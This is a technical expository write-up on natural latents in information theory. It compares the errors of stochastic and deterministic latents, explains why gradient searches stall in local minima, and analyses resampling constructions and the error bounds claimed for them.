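The relevant entropies are h(0.051) ≈ 0.291 and h(0.100) ≈ 0.470. The latent therefore carries 0.89 × 0.709 ≈ 0.631 bits about the pair, and each observable alone reveals about 0.530 of them. The loss is

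0.500 + 3(0.631) − 4(0.530) ≈ 0.275,

where the last step uses unrounded values. Dividing 0.500 by 0.275 gives the reported ratio of about 1.818.

Other latents for the same distribution show what the optimum trades away. All errors are in bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, summed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (t = 0.5) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| t = 0.2 | 0.314 | 0.061 | 0.375 |
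| **Optimum (t = 0.051)** | **0.072** | **0.203** | **0.275** |
| Exact mediator (t = 0.004) | 0 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The exact mediator is a hidden fair bit that X and Y each copy independently, with an error probability of about 5.8%. The optimizer finds a noisier latent with a lower total error, though someone who knew this process would probably name the hidden bit as the natural latent. The noisier latent leaves 0.072 bits of dependence unexplained but reduces the two redundancy errors by 0.155 bits in total, so the hidden bit's total error is 30% higher than the minimum. Reducing t to zero raises the total error further, to about 0.40 bits.

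The copy latent has a high error because it follows X even when Y disagrees, so Y alone then gives the wrong answer. The optimal latent is random in those cases, so it favours neither observable. However, this randomness raises its deterministic errors enough to rule it out in practice. Given both observables, the optimal stochastic latent still has about 0.37 bits of entropy, which counts in both H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), bringing its total deterministic error to about 1.01 bits, twice that of the constant or copy latents.

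The ratio of 1.818 compares the best stochastic latent with the best deterministic one. It does not imply that a small adjustment can turn the optimal stochastic latent into a deterministic latent. At the peak, the two best deterministic latents are a variable with no information and a full copy of one observable, and the best stochastic latent does not closely resemble either.

### Local and global minima

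Harwood and Gillen checked the optimizer's result by calculating the gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) with respect to the encoder's entries, for the latent with the best t. The Hessian's eigenvalues were all positive, so any small change to the encoder increases the error. The latent is therefore a local minimum among all binary encoders, including those that do not follow the pattern in the table. They believed it was also the global minimum but had not proved it, and they suggested checking every other point where the gradient is zero.

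A theorem from data compression settles the question without that check. *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources* (Yu, 2022) studies the same family of distributions. In the Gray–Wyner problem, a sender describes X to one receiver and Y to another, using one message that both receive and a private message for each. Finding the most efficient scheme means minimizing I(X,Y;Λ) while keeping I(X;Λ) at least A and I(Y;Λ) at least B. Gray and Wyner conjectured the answer for this binary source in 1974, but nobody proved it for nearly 50 years.

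The problem is not convex, so the usual optimality equations do not single out a solution. To get around this, Yu rewrote each mutual information as a KL divergence relative to an auxiliary distribution, then dropped the requirement that the solution reproduce P(X,Y). With a carefully chosen auxiliary distribution, this relaxed problem has the same minimum as the original, and Yu solved it using an earlier convexity result.

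Yu's paper is not about natural latents, but the optimum follows from its theorem in three steps. Let G(A,B) be the smallest joint information.

1. By the compact formula, the lowest possible total is the minimum over A and B of I(X;Y) + 3G(A,B) − 2A − 2B.
2. G is convex, because an independent coin flip can mix any two latents, and it is symmetric, because swapping X and Y leaves the distribution unchanged. Averaging a pair (A,B) with (B,A) therefore never raises the total, and a minimum must exist with A = B.
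3. When A = B, Yu's formula has two parts. Up to the amount of information that the exact mediator provides, the best latent is the one in Harwood and Gillen's pattern. Beyond that amount, the lowest total is 2h(m) − 2h(s), where 1 − h(s) = A, and this only increases as A grows.

The global minimum must therefore lie within the one-parameter pattern, between the constant latent and the exact mediator. As shown above, that pattern has only one candidate other than the constant latent, and it is the better of the two when m exceeds 3/4. When m is below 3/4, the constant latent is the global minimum.

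In their experiments, Harwood and Gillen allowed Λ only two values. Yu's theorem covers latents of any size, so allowing more values would not have lowered the stochastic curve anywhere in this family.

### Unequal marginals

Harwood and Gillen also tried marginals for X and Y other than one half. The graphs changed somewhat, but they found no 2×2 distribution with a ratio above 1.82, either by manual exploration or by automated search. This evidence is weaker than the result for equal marginals, because Yu's formula does not apply and a search can miss a narrow region where the ratio is higher.

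For any two binary observables, whatever their marginals, the constant latent stops being a local minimum of the total stochastic error when their correlation exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. In the symmetric family the correlation is 4δ, which again gives a threshold of δ = 1/8. This test is only local, so with unequal marginals a very different latent might have a lower total error than the constant one even at weaker correlations.

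The best deterministic latent changes more. Harwood and Gillen report that when a marginal is far from one half, the constant and copy latents no longer always give the lowest total error, although the bound from these two latents is not extremely loose. As an example with a rare event, suppose that X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.08, each is 1 alone with probability 0.02, and both are 0 otherwise. The total error is 0.258 bits for the constant latent, 0.211 bits for a copy of either observable, and 0.145 bits for a latent that equals 1 only when both observables do.

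The ring argument explains the improvement. The uncertainty from separating two neighbouring cells is no longer the same everywhere. It is 0.072 bits in the row X = 1 and in the column Y = 1, but 0.138 bits in the other row and column. The new latent makes only the two 0.072-bit separations, while a copy makes one of each kind. The new latent is also the best deterministic function for this table, since every other nonconstant function has redundancy errors of at least 0.211 bits.

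Noise lowers the error here as well. If Λ equals 1 with probability 0.9 when both observables are 1, with probability 0.04 when exactly one of them is, and never when both are 0, the total stochastic error is about 0.112 bits. The ratio for this distribution is therefore at least 1.29. Considering only the constant and copy latents would have put the ratio at 1.87 or more, which is higher than the peak for equal marginals, so a search for large gaps among skewed tables has to optimize the deterministic latent properly.

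## Local minima and the limits of larger searches

For two fair bits, Yu's theorem confirms that the optimizer's answer is the best one, but no comparable theorem covers larger tables. Because of the shape of the loss, Harwood and Gillen's optimizer kept getting stuck in local optima on larger tables, and the problem grew quickly with the number of values X and Y could take.

### Why the loss is not convex

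A function is convex if its value at the average of two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so descent can't get trapped.

Each redundancy error is convex in the encoder. I(X;Λ|Y) is the KL divergence from P(X,Y)P(Λ|X,Y) to P(X,Y)P(Λ|Y), and both distributions are linear in the encoder's entries, because P(λ|y) is an average of P(λ|x,y) over x. KL divergence is jointly convex, which means that when two pairs of distributions are averaged, the divergence of the averaged pair is at most the average of the two pairs' divergences. IISc's lecture notes *Mutual information and channel capacity* prove this with a coin flip that chooses between the pairs. When the result of the flip is visible, the divergence is the average of the two. Hiding the result can't make the distributions easier to tell apart, so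 the divergence can't increase.

This argument fails for mediation, because the factored form P(λ)P(x|λ)P(y|λ) is not linear in the encoder. The chain rule gives instead

I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Λ|Y) − I(X;Λ).

The last term is also convex, because mutual information is convex in the channel when the input distribution is fixed, a standard result stated in TU Berlin's *Convexity Properties*. The mediation error is therefore a constant plus one convex function minus another, so it can curve upward or downward.

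Averaging the encoders of two good latents can produce a bad one. Suppose two fair bits disagree 1% of the time. The latents Λ = X and Λ = 1 − X each have a total error of 0.08 bits. Averaging their encoders entry by entry makes Λ a fair coin flip whatever the values of the bits, which is equivalent to a constant latent. Averaging can only help the redundancy errors, but here it raises the mediation error from 0 to 0.92 bits, which is then the total error. The coin-flip mixtures of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran avoid this because the latent includes the result of the flip, which averaging the entries discards.

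Harwood and Gillen tried to use the convexity of the redundancy errors to prove that a good stochastic latent implies a good deterministic one. Any encoder is a random mixture of deterministic functions, so its redundancy error is at most the weighted average of theirs. Unfortunately they needed a bound in the other direction. "Reverse Jensen" inequalities, which limit how far a mixture can fall below the average, gave them only

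stochastic error ≥ κ · (deterministic error) − c,

with κ and c positive. As the stochastic error goes to zero, the constant c swamps it and the bound on the ratio becomes infinite. The pair Λ = X and Λ = 1 − X shows why a term like c is hard to avoid: both have a positive redundancy error and their mixture has none.

### Relabelling and a true trap

Swapping the names of the latent's values doesn't change the errors, so if the latent has k values that behave differently, every minimum has k! equally good copies (3,628,800 for ten values). A search needs to find only one of them.

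A loss that is unchanged by relabelling the latent's values must be non-convex to reward an informative latent. Averaging an encoder over all its relabellings gives a latent that is uniformly random in every cell. If the loss were convex, this uninformative latent's loss would be no higher than the original encoder's.

Some local minima are also worse than others. Suppose X and Y are always equal and take four values with equal probability, and the latent may take four values as well. The loss reduces to 2 − I(X;Λ) bits, and a copy of X has zero loss. Now consider this encoder:

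| Value of X and Y | Latent value |
|---|---|
| 1 | a |
| 2 | a |
| 3 | b |
| 4 | c or d, with equal probability |

The loss is 0.5 bits, and no small change lowers it. The label d would be more useful for separating X = 1 from X = 2, but sending X = 1 to d with a small probability makes d ambiguous and raises the loss. For example, sending X = 1 to c instead of a with a probability of 10% raises the loss to 0.57 bits. To escape this minimum, the search must stop using d for X = 4 and then reassign it, but the first step leaves the loss exactly unchanged, so the gradient does not favor it.

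### Stalling at the constant latent

Descent can also stall at points that are not minima. Under the update rule, an encoder with the same row in every cell is stationary, even if better latents are nearby.

The same thing happens in the information bottleneck, which compresses X into a variable Z while keeping information about Y by minimizing I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z). *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) proves that the encoder that ignores X is a stationary point for every β, because the log ratio of P(z|x) to P(z) is zero everywhere. Descent can leave this point only if some slight dependence of Z on X lowers the loss to second order, which requires that β exceed 1 and that X and Y be dependent.

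The second-order calculation for natural latents gives a simple threshold. Start with a constant latent that uses all its values, and multiply each P(λ) by 1 + ηg(x,y), where η is small and g can differ between latent values. To second order, the information Λ carries about a variable is proportional to the variance of g that the variable explains. By the compact formula, the change in the total stochastic error is then proportional to

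3 Var(g) − 2 Var(E[g|X]) − 2 Var(E[g|Y]).

Let ρ be the maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. The maximum sum of the two explained variances is (1 + ρ)Var(g), so the most favourable change is proportional to 1 − 2ρ. The constant latent is therefore a local minimum when ρ is below 1/2 and a saddle when it is above, which extends the threshold for binary observables to tables of any size.

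Harwood found the binary threshold encouraging for larger tables because it suggested that a latent could merge nearly independent states without widening the gap between the deterministic and stochastic errors. The general threshold supports this conclusion only locally.

Just above the threshold, escape is slow. For two fair bits that agree 76% of the time, a step of size 1 in the update rule increases the useful component of the scores by about 1.1%. If the scores start around 0.01, that component takes about 420 steps to reach 1. The loss falls by only about 10⁻⁸ bits per step at first, so an optimizer with an ordinary stopping rule would halt and return the constant latent.

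### Stalling near a copy latent

The copy latent Λ = X causes the opposite difficulty, because the loss falls away from it infinitely steeply and the optimizer still barely moves. In terms of entropies, the total stochastic error is

I(X;Y) − H(Λ) − 3H(Λ|X,Y) + 2H(Λ|X) + 2H(Λ|Y).

Suppose that in one cell (x,y), which has probability p, Λ takes the value x′ with a small probability ε instead of always equalling x. Suppose also that x′ occurs with y, as it must in a table with no zeros.

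- Given both observables, Λ was certain and now is not. H(Λ|X,Y) rises by about pε log(1/ε).
- Given X alone, Λ was also certain, so H(Λ|X) rises by about the same amount.
- Given Y alone, Λ could already equal x′. H(Λ|Y) changes only in proportion to ε, and so does H(Λ).

The total change is (−3 + 2)pε log(1/ε) = −pε log(1/ε), plus terms proportional to ε. For small enough ε, the logarithmic term dominates and the loss falls, so the copy latent is not a local minimum. The reduction comes from I(X;Λ|Y), because with the noise Λ depends slightly less on X given Y.

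An exact calculation agrees for fair bits X and Y that disagree 11% of the time, with the noise added in the cell X = 0, Y = 1, where p = 0.055. The last column gives the slope with respect to the softmax score of the new value.

| ε | Change in loss (bits) | −pε log₂(1/ε) | Slope in ε | Slope in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0240 | −0.0183 | −0.16 | −0.014 |
| 0.01 | −0.0043 | −0.0037 | −0.35 | −0.0034 |
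| 0.001 | −0.00061 | −0.00055 | −0.53 | −0.00053 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | −1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | −1.08 | −1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

As ε shrinks, the objective's slope with respect to ε grows without limit, but its slope with respect to the score vanishes, because changing a score by one unit changes ε by only about ε itself. The number of steps needed to leave the region near a copy latent therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/ε. A search that begins with small random scores starts far from this region, but one that begins at a copy latent, or reaches one by taking too large a step, may return it as the optimum.

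The same count works for other deterministic latents. Noise lowers the total stochastic error whenever it moves a cell towards a value that Λ already takes elsewhere in that cell's row or column. So on a table with no zeros, only the constant latent can be a local minimum among the deterministic latents. Whenever the best deterministic latent is not constant, some noisy latent has a strictly lower total stochastic error.

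The total deterministic error behaves in the opposite way, because it counts noise in full in both H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). The same perturbation of a copy latent raises the loss by about pε log(1/ε), and adding noise to a constant latent raises it by twice that. The constant latent and both copies are therefore strict local minima for every table, including the table of blocks, where the constant has an error of 1 bit and the block label has none. Gradient descent on this error can end at any of these trivial latents, however good the alternatives are.

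### The search over 3×3 tables

Harwood and Gillen wanted to know whether larger observables allow a bigger gap between the best deterministic and stochastic latents than the 1.82 they had found for binary ones. Their outer loop used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next distribution to try. For each 3×3 distribution, an inner loop looked for the best stochastic and deterministic latents. The automated searches, which also covered the general 2×2 case, ran for tens of hours, and they also did a lot of manual exploration.

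The largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were larger, but these turned out to be bad local minima in the inner loop.

Those failures must have been in the deterministic search. Both inner searches can only overestimate the error they are minimizing. If the stochastic search gets stuck in a local minimum, the denominator is too large and the reported ratio too small, so a real counterexample can be missed. If the deterministic search gets stuck, the numerator is too large, which can produce a false counterexample. The outer loop makes false counterexamples more likely because it looks for tables with high ratios, and a failed deterministic search raises a table's ratio.

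Invented counterexamples are much easier to deal with than hidden ones, because finding a better deterministic latent shows they are false. A hidden counterexample looks like any other table with an unremarkable ratio, so nothing prompts anyone to check it.

Harwood and Gillen consider the failure to find a worse ratio moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but it is weak evidence about the size of the largest ratio. A 2×2 table is also a 3×3 table with an empty third row and column, so 3×3 tables can have ratios arbitrarily close to 1.818. The search results clustered at 1.79, below values already known to be achievable. The comments on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* include an explicit distribution whose ratio exceeds 2.

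### Counting partitions instead

If a deterministic latent has to be an exact function of the observables, a computer can check every possible function for a small table instead of using a gradient search. Up to relabelling, each function is a partition of the table's cells into groups that share a latent value, so there are finitely many to check. The number of latent values also doesn't have to be chosen in advance, because the partitions include every possible number of groups.

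| Table | Cells | Partitions | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 15 | instant |
| 2×3 | 6 | 203 | instant |
| 3×3 | 9 | 21,147 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3×4 | 12 | 4,213,597 | 4 seconds |
| 4×4 | 16 | 10,480,142,147 | 3 hours |
| 5×5 | 25 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 147,000 years |

Enumeration is therefore practical inside an outer loop for 3×3 tables, possible for a single 4×4 table and hopeless beyond that.

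Stochastic latents have no equivalent list. By Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's bound, a 3×3 table might need a latent with up to 11 values, which leaves 90 continuous numbers to adjust. This matters less when looking for a counterexample, because any stochastic latent gives an upper bound on the lowest stochastic error. Dividing the exact deterministic minimum by that latent's error therefore gives a ratio that the distribution attains or exceeds. Showing that no table has a larger ratio requires a lower bound on the stochastic error, which descent never provides.

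### The xor examples

Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with error ε implies a deterministic one with error of roughly ε (2ε or 3ε would be fine). An apparent counterexample in the discussion of the bounty shows how much the conclusion depends on which deterministic latents one tries.

A commenter built two observables, A and B, from three hidden bits. X is 1 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.44, Z is a copy of X, and otherwise it is a fresh draw with the same 0.9 chance of being 1. Y is an independent fair bit. The observables are A = X xor Y and B = Y xor Z, where xor gives 1 when its inputs differ. The proposed stochastic latent is Y.

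A reply corrected the commenter's initial claim that A and B are independent given Y. They are dependent because Z sometimes copies X. The correction did not change the numerical result. The commenter measured each latent by its largest single error rather than by the sum of its errors, and tried X, Y, Z, A, B, A xor B, and X xor Y xor Z as deterministic latents. All had a largest error more than five times that of Y as a stochastic latent. Later in the thread, someone noticed that "A and B", which is 1 only when both observables are 1, lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

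The example is easy to check because A and B are fair bits that differ about 10% of the time, so they belong to the previous section's symmetric family. Y has the same form as the optimal latent for that family. It is a fair coin when A and B differ, and the probability t is 0.055, close to the best value of 0.043. Y is a stochastic latent, and its three errors are 0.089, 0.091 and 0.091 bits, which total 0.271. The ratios below compare each deterministic latent with these figures.

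| Deterministic latent | Largest error | Ratio | Total error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.528 | 5.8 | 0.528 | 1.95 |
| Copy of A | 0.472 | 5.2 | 0.472 | 1.74 |
| Y | 0.469 | 5.1 | 1.027 | 3.78 |
| A and B | 0.236 | 2.6 | 0.479 | 1.76 |

The example is unremarkable when measured by total error. The copy latent gives a ratio of 1.74, or 1.75 against the best stochastic latent, and both are below the family's peak of 1.82. The ratio of 5 arises because all of a copy's error is in one term, while Y's error is spread almost evenly over three. "A and B" has a slightly higher total error than the copy, but that error is divided between the two redundancy errors, which halves the largest one. The ring argument shows that none of the 15 partitions does better on this measure.

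According to the thread, a random-restart hill climb also easily finds examples with ratios above 5, even when the list includes "A and B" and "A or B". The climb repeatedly starts from a random distribution over X, Y and Z and keeps changes that raise the ratio. These examples did not refute the conjecture either. Only five of the latents named are functions of A and B, so ten of the 15 partitions are missing, including the constant. Omitting the constant can by itself inflate a ratio, since the constant latent is nearly perfect when A and B are almost independent.

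Even a ratio above 5 over all 15 partitions would not have ruled out every constant. A sum of three errors is at most three times the largest, so if the total deterministic error is always at most C times the total stochastic error, the largest deterministic error is at most 3C times the largest stochastic one. A ratio of 5 between the largest errors is therefore consistent with C as low as 5/3. Such a ratio would have ruled out the bounty's hoped-for bound of 2ε or 3ε on the largest error, but only a family of distributions with ratios growing without limit could rule out every constant.

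The commenter advised using this construction to test any general method for removing a latent's randomness. Most earlier attempts had tried to round a continuous latent to fewer digits. Y is already a single bit and can't be rounded further, so a successful method has to replace it with a different variable.

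## Constructing a latent by resampling the observables

The 2024 post *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a way to compute a latent without an optimizer. Wentworth and Lorell redraw every observable once and use the redrawn values as the latent. For each i, X′i is a fresh sample from the distribution of Xi given all the other observables, written X₋i. The latent is the whole list X′ = (X′1, …, X′n), and its encoder is

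P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = ∏ᵢ P(Xi = x′i | X₋i = x₋i).

This construction resembles one step of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods that repeatedly redraw variables, each conditional on the others. Here, the construction redraws all the variables simultaneously and only once, each conditional on the original values of the others.

An earlier post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, gives the intuition using a collection of genomes. The procedure discards one genome and samples a replacement based on the rest. The replacement matches the others wherever they all agree, and if about 10% of them carry a mutation, it carries that mutation with roughly 10% probability. Any information found only in the discarded genome is lost. According to the post, after many repetitions on randomly chosen genomes, the information that survives should be the highly redundant part.

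### Three batches of die rolls

Let X1, X2 and X3 each be 500 rolls of the same biased die. We get X′1 by drawing a bias from the posterior distribution given the 1000 rolls in X2 and X3, then simulating 500 rolls of a die with that bias. We get X′2 from X1 and X3 in the same way, and X′3 from X1 and X2, drawing a new bias each time. The latent consists of all 1500 simulated rolls.

Suppose X2 and X3 together contain 300 sixes. X′1 then contains about 150 sixes, with a standard deviation of about 13. Resampling preserves the rate of sixes but not the order of the rolls in X1, because X2 and X3 contain no information about that order.

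Some of the chance variation in X1 carries over to X′. If X1 happens to contain 20 more sixes than expected, X′2 and X′3 will each contain about 10 more on average. Someone who sees only X2 can't predict that excess, so X′ has a redundancy error.

When an exact natural latent exists, the redrawn variables carry no information about the original values beyond that latent. In the earlier table of blocks, suppose X = 1 and Y = 2. The redrawn X is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and so is the redrawn Y. Together they identify the block but give no other information about the original values, so all three stochastic errors are zero.

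### Strong redundancy is enough

A natural latent normally has to pass separate tests for mediation and redundancy. For X′, a small strong redundancy error guarantees that each observable is nearly independent of the rest given X′.

The proof relies on one fact about the construction: X′j has the same joint distribution with X₋j as Xj has. The strong redundancy error of X′ for Xj is

I(X₋j;X′|Xj) = H(X₋j|Xj) − H(X₋j|Xj,X′).

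Because of the matching joint distributions, H(X₋j|Xj) equals H(X₋j|X′j). This is at least H(X₋j|X′), since knowing all of X′ can't leave more uncertainty than knowing one part of it. So

I(X₋j;X′|Xj) ≥ H(X₋j|X′) − H(X₋j|Xj,X′) = I(Xj;X₋j|X′).

The right-hand side is the dependence between Xj and the other observables once X′ is known. If it is small for every j, the observables are nearly independent as a group given X′, because the joint independence rule in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* bounds the total mediation error by the sum of these terms.

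### Competitive optimality

The errors trade off against each other, so there is usually a surface of Pareto-optimal latents, for which no error can fall without another rising. Wentworth and Lorell found it too much trouble to compute a point on that surface and settled for competitive optimality, which means that X′ is at most a bounded amount worse than any other latent.

For three observables, let ε_med be the mediation error of some latent Λ and ε_red its largest strong redundancy error. The theorem says that the strong redundancy error of X′ is at most

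9 ε_med + 7 ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, each representing a factorization of a distribution. Writing the same four steps in terms of mutual information gives the same constants.

1. **Each observable nearly mediates between the other two.** Once X1 is known, X2 tells at most ε_red about Λ. Once Λ is known as well, X2 tells at most ε_med about X3. Hence I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.
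2. **X′ has a small weak redundancy error.** Suppose X1 and X3 are known and X2 is not. X2 played no part in drawing X′2. It did affect X′3, but X′3 is related to X1 and X2 just as X3 is, so by step 1 X2 adds at most ε_med + ε_red to what X1 tells about it. The same holds for X′1, which gives a total of 2(ε_med + ε_red).
3. **Λ nearly mediates between X and X′.** Given Λ, X3 shares at most ε_med with X1 and X2. Once they are known too, X3 adds at most the weak redundancy error from step 2. That makes 3ε_med + 2ε_red for one observable and 9ε_med + 6ε_red for all three.
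4. **X′ has a small strong redundancy error.** Once one observable is known, the others add at most ε_red about Λ. Given Λ, all the observables together tell at most 9ε_med + 6ε_red about X′. Adding these gives 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

The theorem is most useful when X′ has a large redundancy error, because every other latent must then have substantial errors too. Gradient descent doesn't provide a lower bound on those errors.

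### Why two observables are not enough

Step 1 needs a third observable, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* states that its proof doesn't cover the case of two. With two observables, no constants make the error bound hold for this construction, although Wentworth and Lorell thought a two-variable version should work and would probably improve the constants considerably.

Suppose a warning light Y comes on with a small probability w. A fault X is present half the time when the light is on and never when it is off. The copy latent Λ = X mediates exactly. Its only error is the uncertainty about the fault given the light, which is w bits.

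To construct X′, we redraw the fault from the state of the light. Someone who knows only that there was no original fault can't rule out that the light was on and that the redrawn fault is present. This possibility is very unlikely, but rare events contribute more entropy than their probability suggests. For small w, the resulting redundancy error is approximately

(w/4) log₂(4e/w) − w/2.

| Probability of a warning | Error of X′ as a multiple of the copy's |
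|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2.9 |
| One in a million | 5.3 |
| One in a billion | 7.8 |

The ratio grows without limit as w shrinks. A third observable that also recorded the warning would rule this example out. It would match Y exactly, so it and Y would remain dependent given X, which would count towards the copy latent's mediation error.

With two observables, X′1 is a copy of X1 redrawn from X2. This is a special case of the operation in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a 2025 post that redraws an existing latent from one observable. Gillen and Harwood showed that the post's theorem is false. Its proof uses a second-order approximation of KL divergences where the approximation isn't valid.

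This flaw does not affect the 2024 theorem for three observables, because its proof never approximates a KL divergence. Each step either splits mutual information exactly by the chain rule or drops a term that can't be negative.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* also contained a mistake, which its authors have since marked. One of its minor rules allowed reordering variables freely within a fully connected part of a diagram, but this can fail when arrows enter that part from outside. The four steps above don't use this rule.

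### Twenty-four noisy measurements

Wentworth and Lorell checked the construction numerically on the first section's system of 24 noisy measurements, whose hidden quantity θ is a known approximate natural latent. θ has a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Their code calculates X′ from the distribution of the observables alone, then measures the errors of X′ and θ in bits.

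| Error | Known latent θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 5.125482 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001046 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.138992 | 2.130707 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.030377 | 0.030057 |

The strong redundancy value is for one randomly chosen observable, but by symmetry it is the same for all 24. The tiny mediation error for θ is rounding error, since the observables are exactly independent given θ.

The other two errors for θ follow from the earlier formula, half the base-2 logarithm of a ratio of precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. θ starts with a precision of 1, and each measurement adds 1/0.25 = 4. The precision is therefore 5 after one measurement, 93 after 23 and 97 after all 24, so

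strong redundancy error = ½ log₂(97/5) = 2.139 bits,

weak redundancy error = ½ log₂(97/93) = 0.030 bits.

X′ does about as well because averaging its 24 components nearly reproduces a draw from the posterior distribution of θ. Each component is an estimate of θ from the other 23 measurements, plus noise with variance 0.25 + 1/93 ≈ 0.261. Averaging reduces the noise variance to 0.0109, close to the posterior variance of θ, which is 0.0103. X′ carries 3.291 bits about the measurements, and θ carries 3.300. Almost all of the difference is information that a single measurement would not have revealed, so the strong redundancy error of X′ is slightly lower than θ's.

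With fewer observables, the noise averages out less well. Grouping the 24 measurements into three batches of eight gives strong redundancy errors of 0.778 bits for θ and 0.750 bits for X′, but raises the mediation error of X′ from 0.001 to 0.081 bits.

### What the measurement rules out

For θ, the theorem's formula gives 9 × 0 + 7 × 2.139, or about 15 bits. The measured error of X′ is 2.13 bits, about a seventh of that.

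*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* then applies the theorem in reverse to conclude that no latent for this system has 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. An exact mediator would therefore have a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits, and a latent with equal mediation and redundancy errors would have at least 0.13 bits of each. These limits are weak, since the strong redundancy errors of θ and X′ both exceed 2.1 bits.

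Applying these constants to 24 observables is also a problem, because they come from a proof for three. Repeating the four steps with n observables gives n² and n² − n + 1, which are 576 and 553 when n is 24.

The error bound must grow somewhat with n. Consider 24 fair bits that are random except that the number of ones is always even. A constant latent has a mediation error of 1 bit and no redundancy error, so if the constants 9 and 7 held here, the strong redundancy error of X′ would be at most 9 bits. But any 23 of the bits determine the last one, so each redrawn bit equals the original, and X′ is a complete copy of the data with a strong redundancy error of 22 bits.

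A different count gives a bound that grows only linearly. The components of X′ are drawn independently given X, so the redundancy error of the whole list is at most the sum of the components' errors. When Xk is the known observable, step 1 bounds the error of every component except X′k by ε_med + ε_red. Using the same inequality three times bounds the error of X′k. The total is

(n + 2)(ε_med + ε_red).

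For three observables, the bound is 5ε_med + 5ε_red, which improves on both original constants. The even-parity example has an error of n − 2 bits when ε_med + ε_red is 1, so the linear growth can't be removed. For the 24 measurements, the bound rules out only latents with ε_med + ε_red below 2.13/26, or about 0.08 bits.

Step 1 alone gives a much stronger limit, and it doesn't require X′ at all. Set aside one measurement and split the other 23 into groups of 12 and 11. By the reasoning in step 1, the information these two groups share, once the first measurement is known, is at most ε_med + ε_red for any latent. Here that information is

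½ log₂[(53 × 49)/(5 × 97)] = 1.21 bits,

where 53 and 49 are the precisions after adding each group to the first measurement. So no latent for this system has ε_med + ε_red below 1.21 bits, and θ, at 2.14, is within a factor of 1.8 of the best possible value. This also confirms the post's conclusion about the 24 measurements, even though its constants don't apply to them.

### Resampling compared with descent

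Resampling doesn't require choosing weights, a step size, a starting point or, in advance, the number of values the latent can take. It also can't get stuck in a local minimum. In the previous section's example, where X and Y are always equal, descent can stop at a loss of half a bit, while resampling gives an exact copy of X, with a loss of zero.

Resampling doesn't minimize the errors, though, and they can be well above the minimum. For two fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, the total stochastic errors are as follows.

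| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, summed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best latent | 0.072 | 0.203 | 0.275 |
| Constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| X′ | 0.096 | 0.427 | 0.523 |

X′ has almost twice the error of the latent that descent finds, and slightly more than either trivial latent. There are only two noisy bits, so very little of the noise averages out.

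X′ is also as large as the data. In the die example it is a list of 1500 rolls, and for a nearly fair die about 3,900 bits of that list are fresh noise. This noise does not increase the stochastic errors, but it adds its full entropy to H(X′|X1) and the other deterministic errors. The construction does not identify which features matter, so a person must recognize them before reducing the rolls to face counts or the Gaussian measurements to an average.

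Computation also limits this construction. Drawing one value of X′ for 24 binary observables takes only 24 random draws, but the latent has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible values. Calculating its errors exactly requires summing over both these values and the possible values of the data. The Gaussian case avoids this because a covariance matrix describes the whole joint distribution. The construction also needs the distribution of each observable given all the others, which is much harder to obtain when only samples are available.

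A commenter on *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* asked how to use the method to find natural latents in Llama, Meta's family of language models. The respondent said that researchers would more typically find a candidate signal inside the model by whatever method worked, then test whether it satisfied the two conditions. Resampling would mainly help when someone needed to rule out a better latent, for example when designing a toy environment with known natural latents for training a system. Until recently, the respondent had thought of calculating latents this way as the central use.

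## Numerical attacks on the resampling error bounds

An optimizer can also test a claimed inequality between errors by varying the whole joint distribution of X, Y and Λ to maximize the ratio of one side to the other. A ratio above the claimed constant refutes the inequality, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. Gillen and Harwood used this method to refute the 2025 resampling theorem mentioned in the previous section, after its authors had dismissed similar evidence as rounding error.

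### The claim of August 2025

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* proposes a simple way to clean up a latent, which is to replace Λ with Λ′, a fresh draw from P(Λ|Y). (This redraws an existing latent, unlike the construction in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which redraws the observables.) Λ′ depends on the observables only through Y, so I(X;Λ′|Y) is exactly zero. If X and Y contained almost the same information about Λ, the redrawing should change very little, and the other redundancy error should stay small too. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that if I(X;Λ|Y) and I(Y;Λ|X) are both at most ε, and no outcome has zero probability, then

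I(Y;Λ′|X) ≤ 9ε.

They gave a proof in three steps.

1. **Scale the errors down.** Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise a constant that Λ never equals. This multiplies every redundancy error by exactly p, before and after resampling. Any violation of the bound would therefore also occur at arbitrarily small errors, so it is enough to prove the bound there.
2. **Replace KL divergence with a distance.** For two distributions that are close together, D(P‖Q) is approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)² in nats (units of 1.44 bits). The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary Euclidean distance, squared, between the two lists of square roots.
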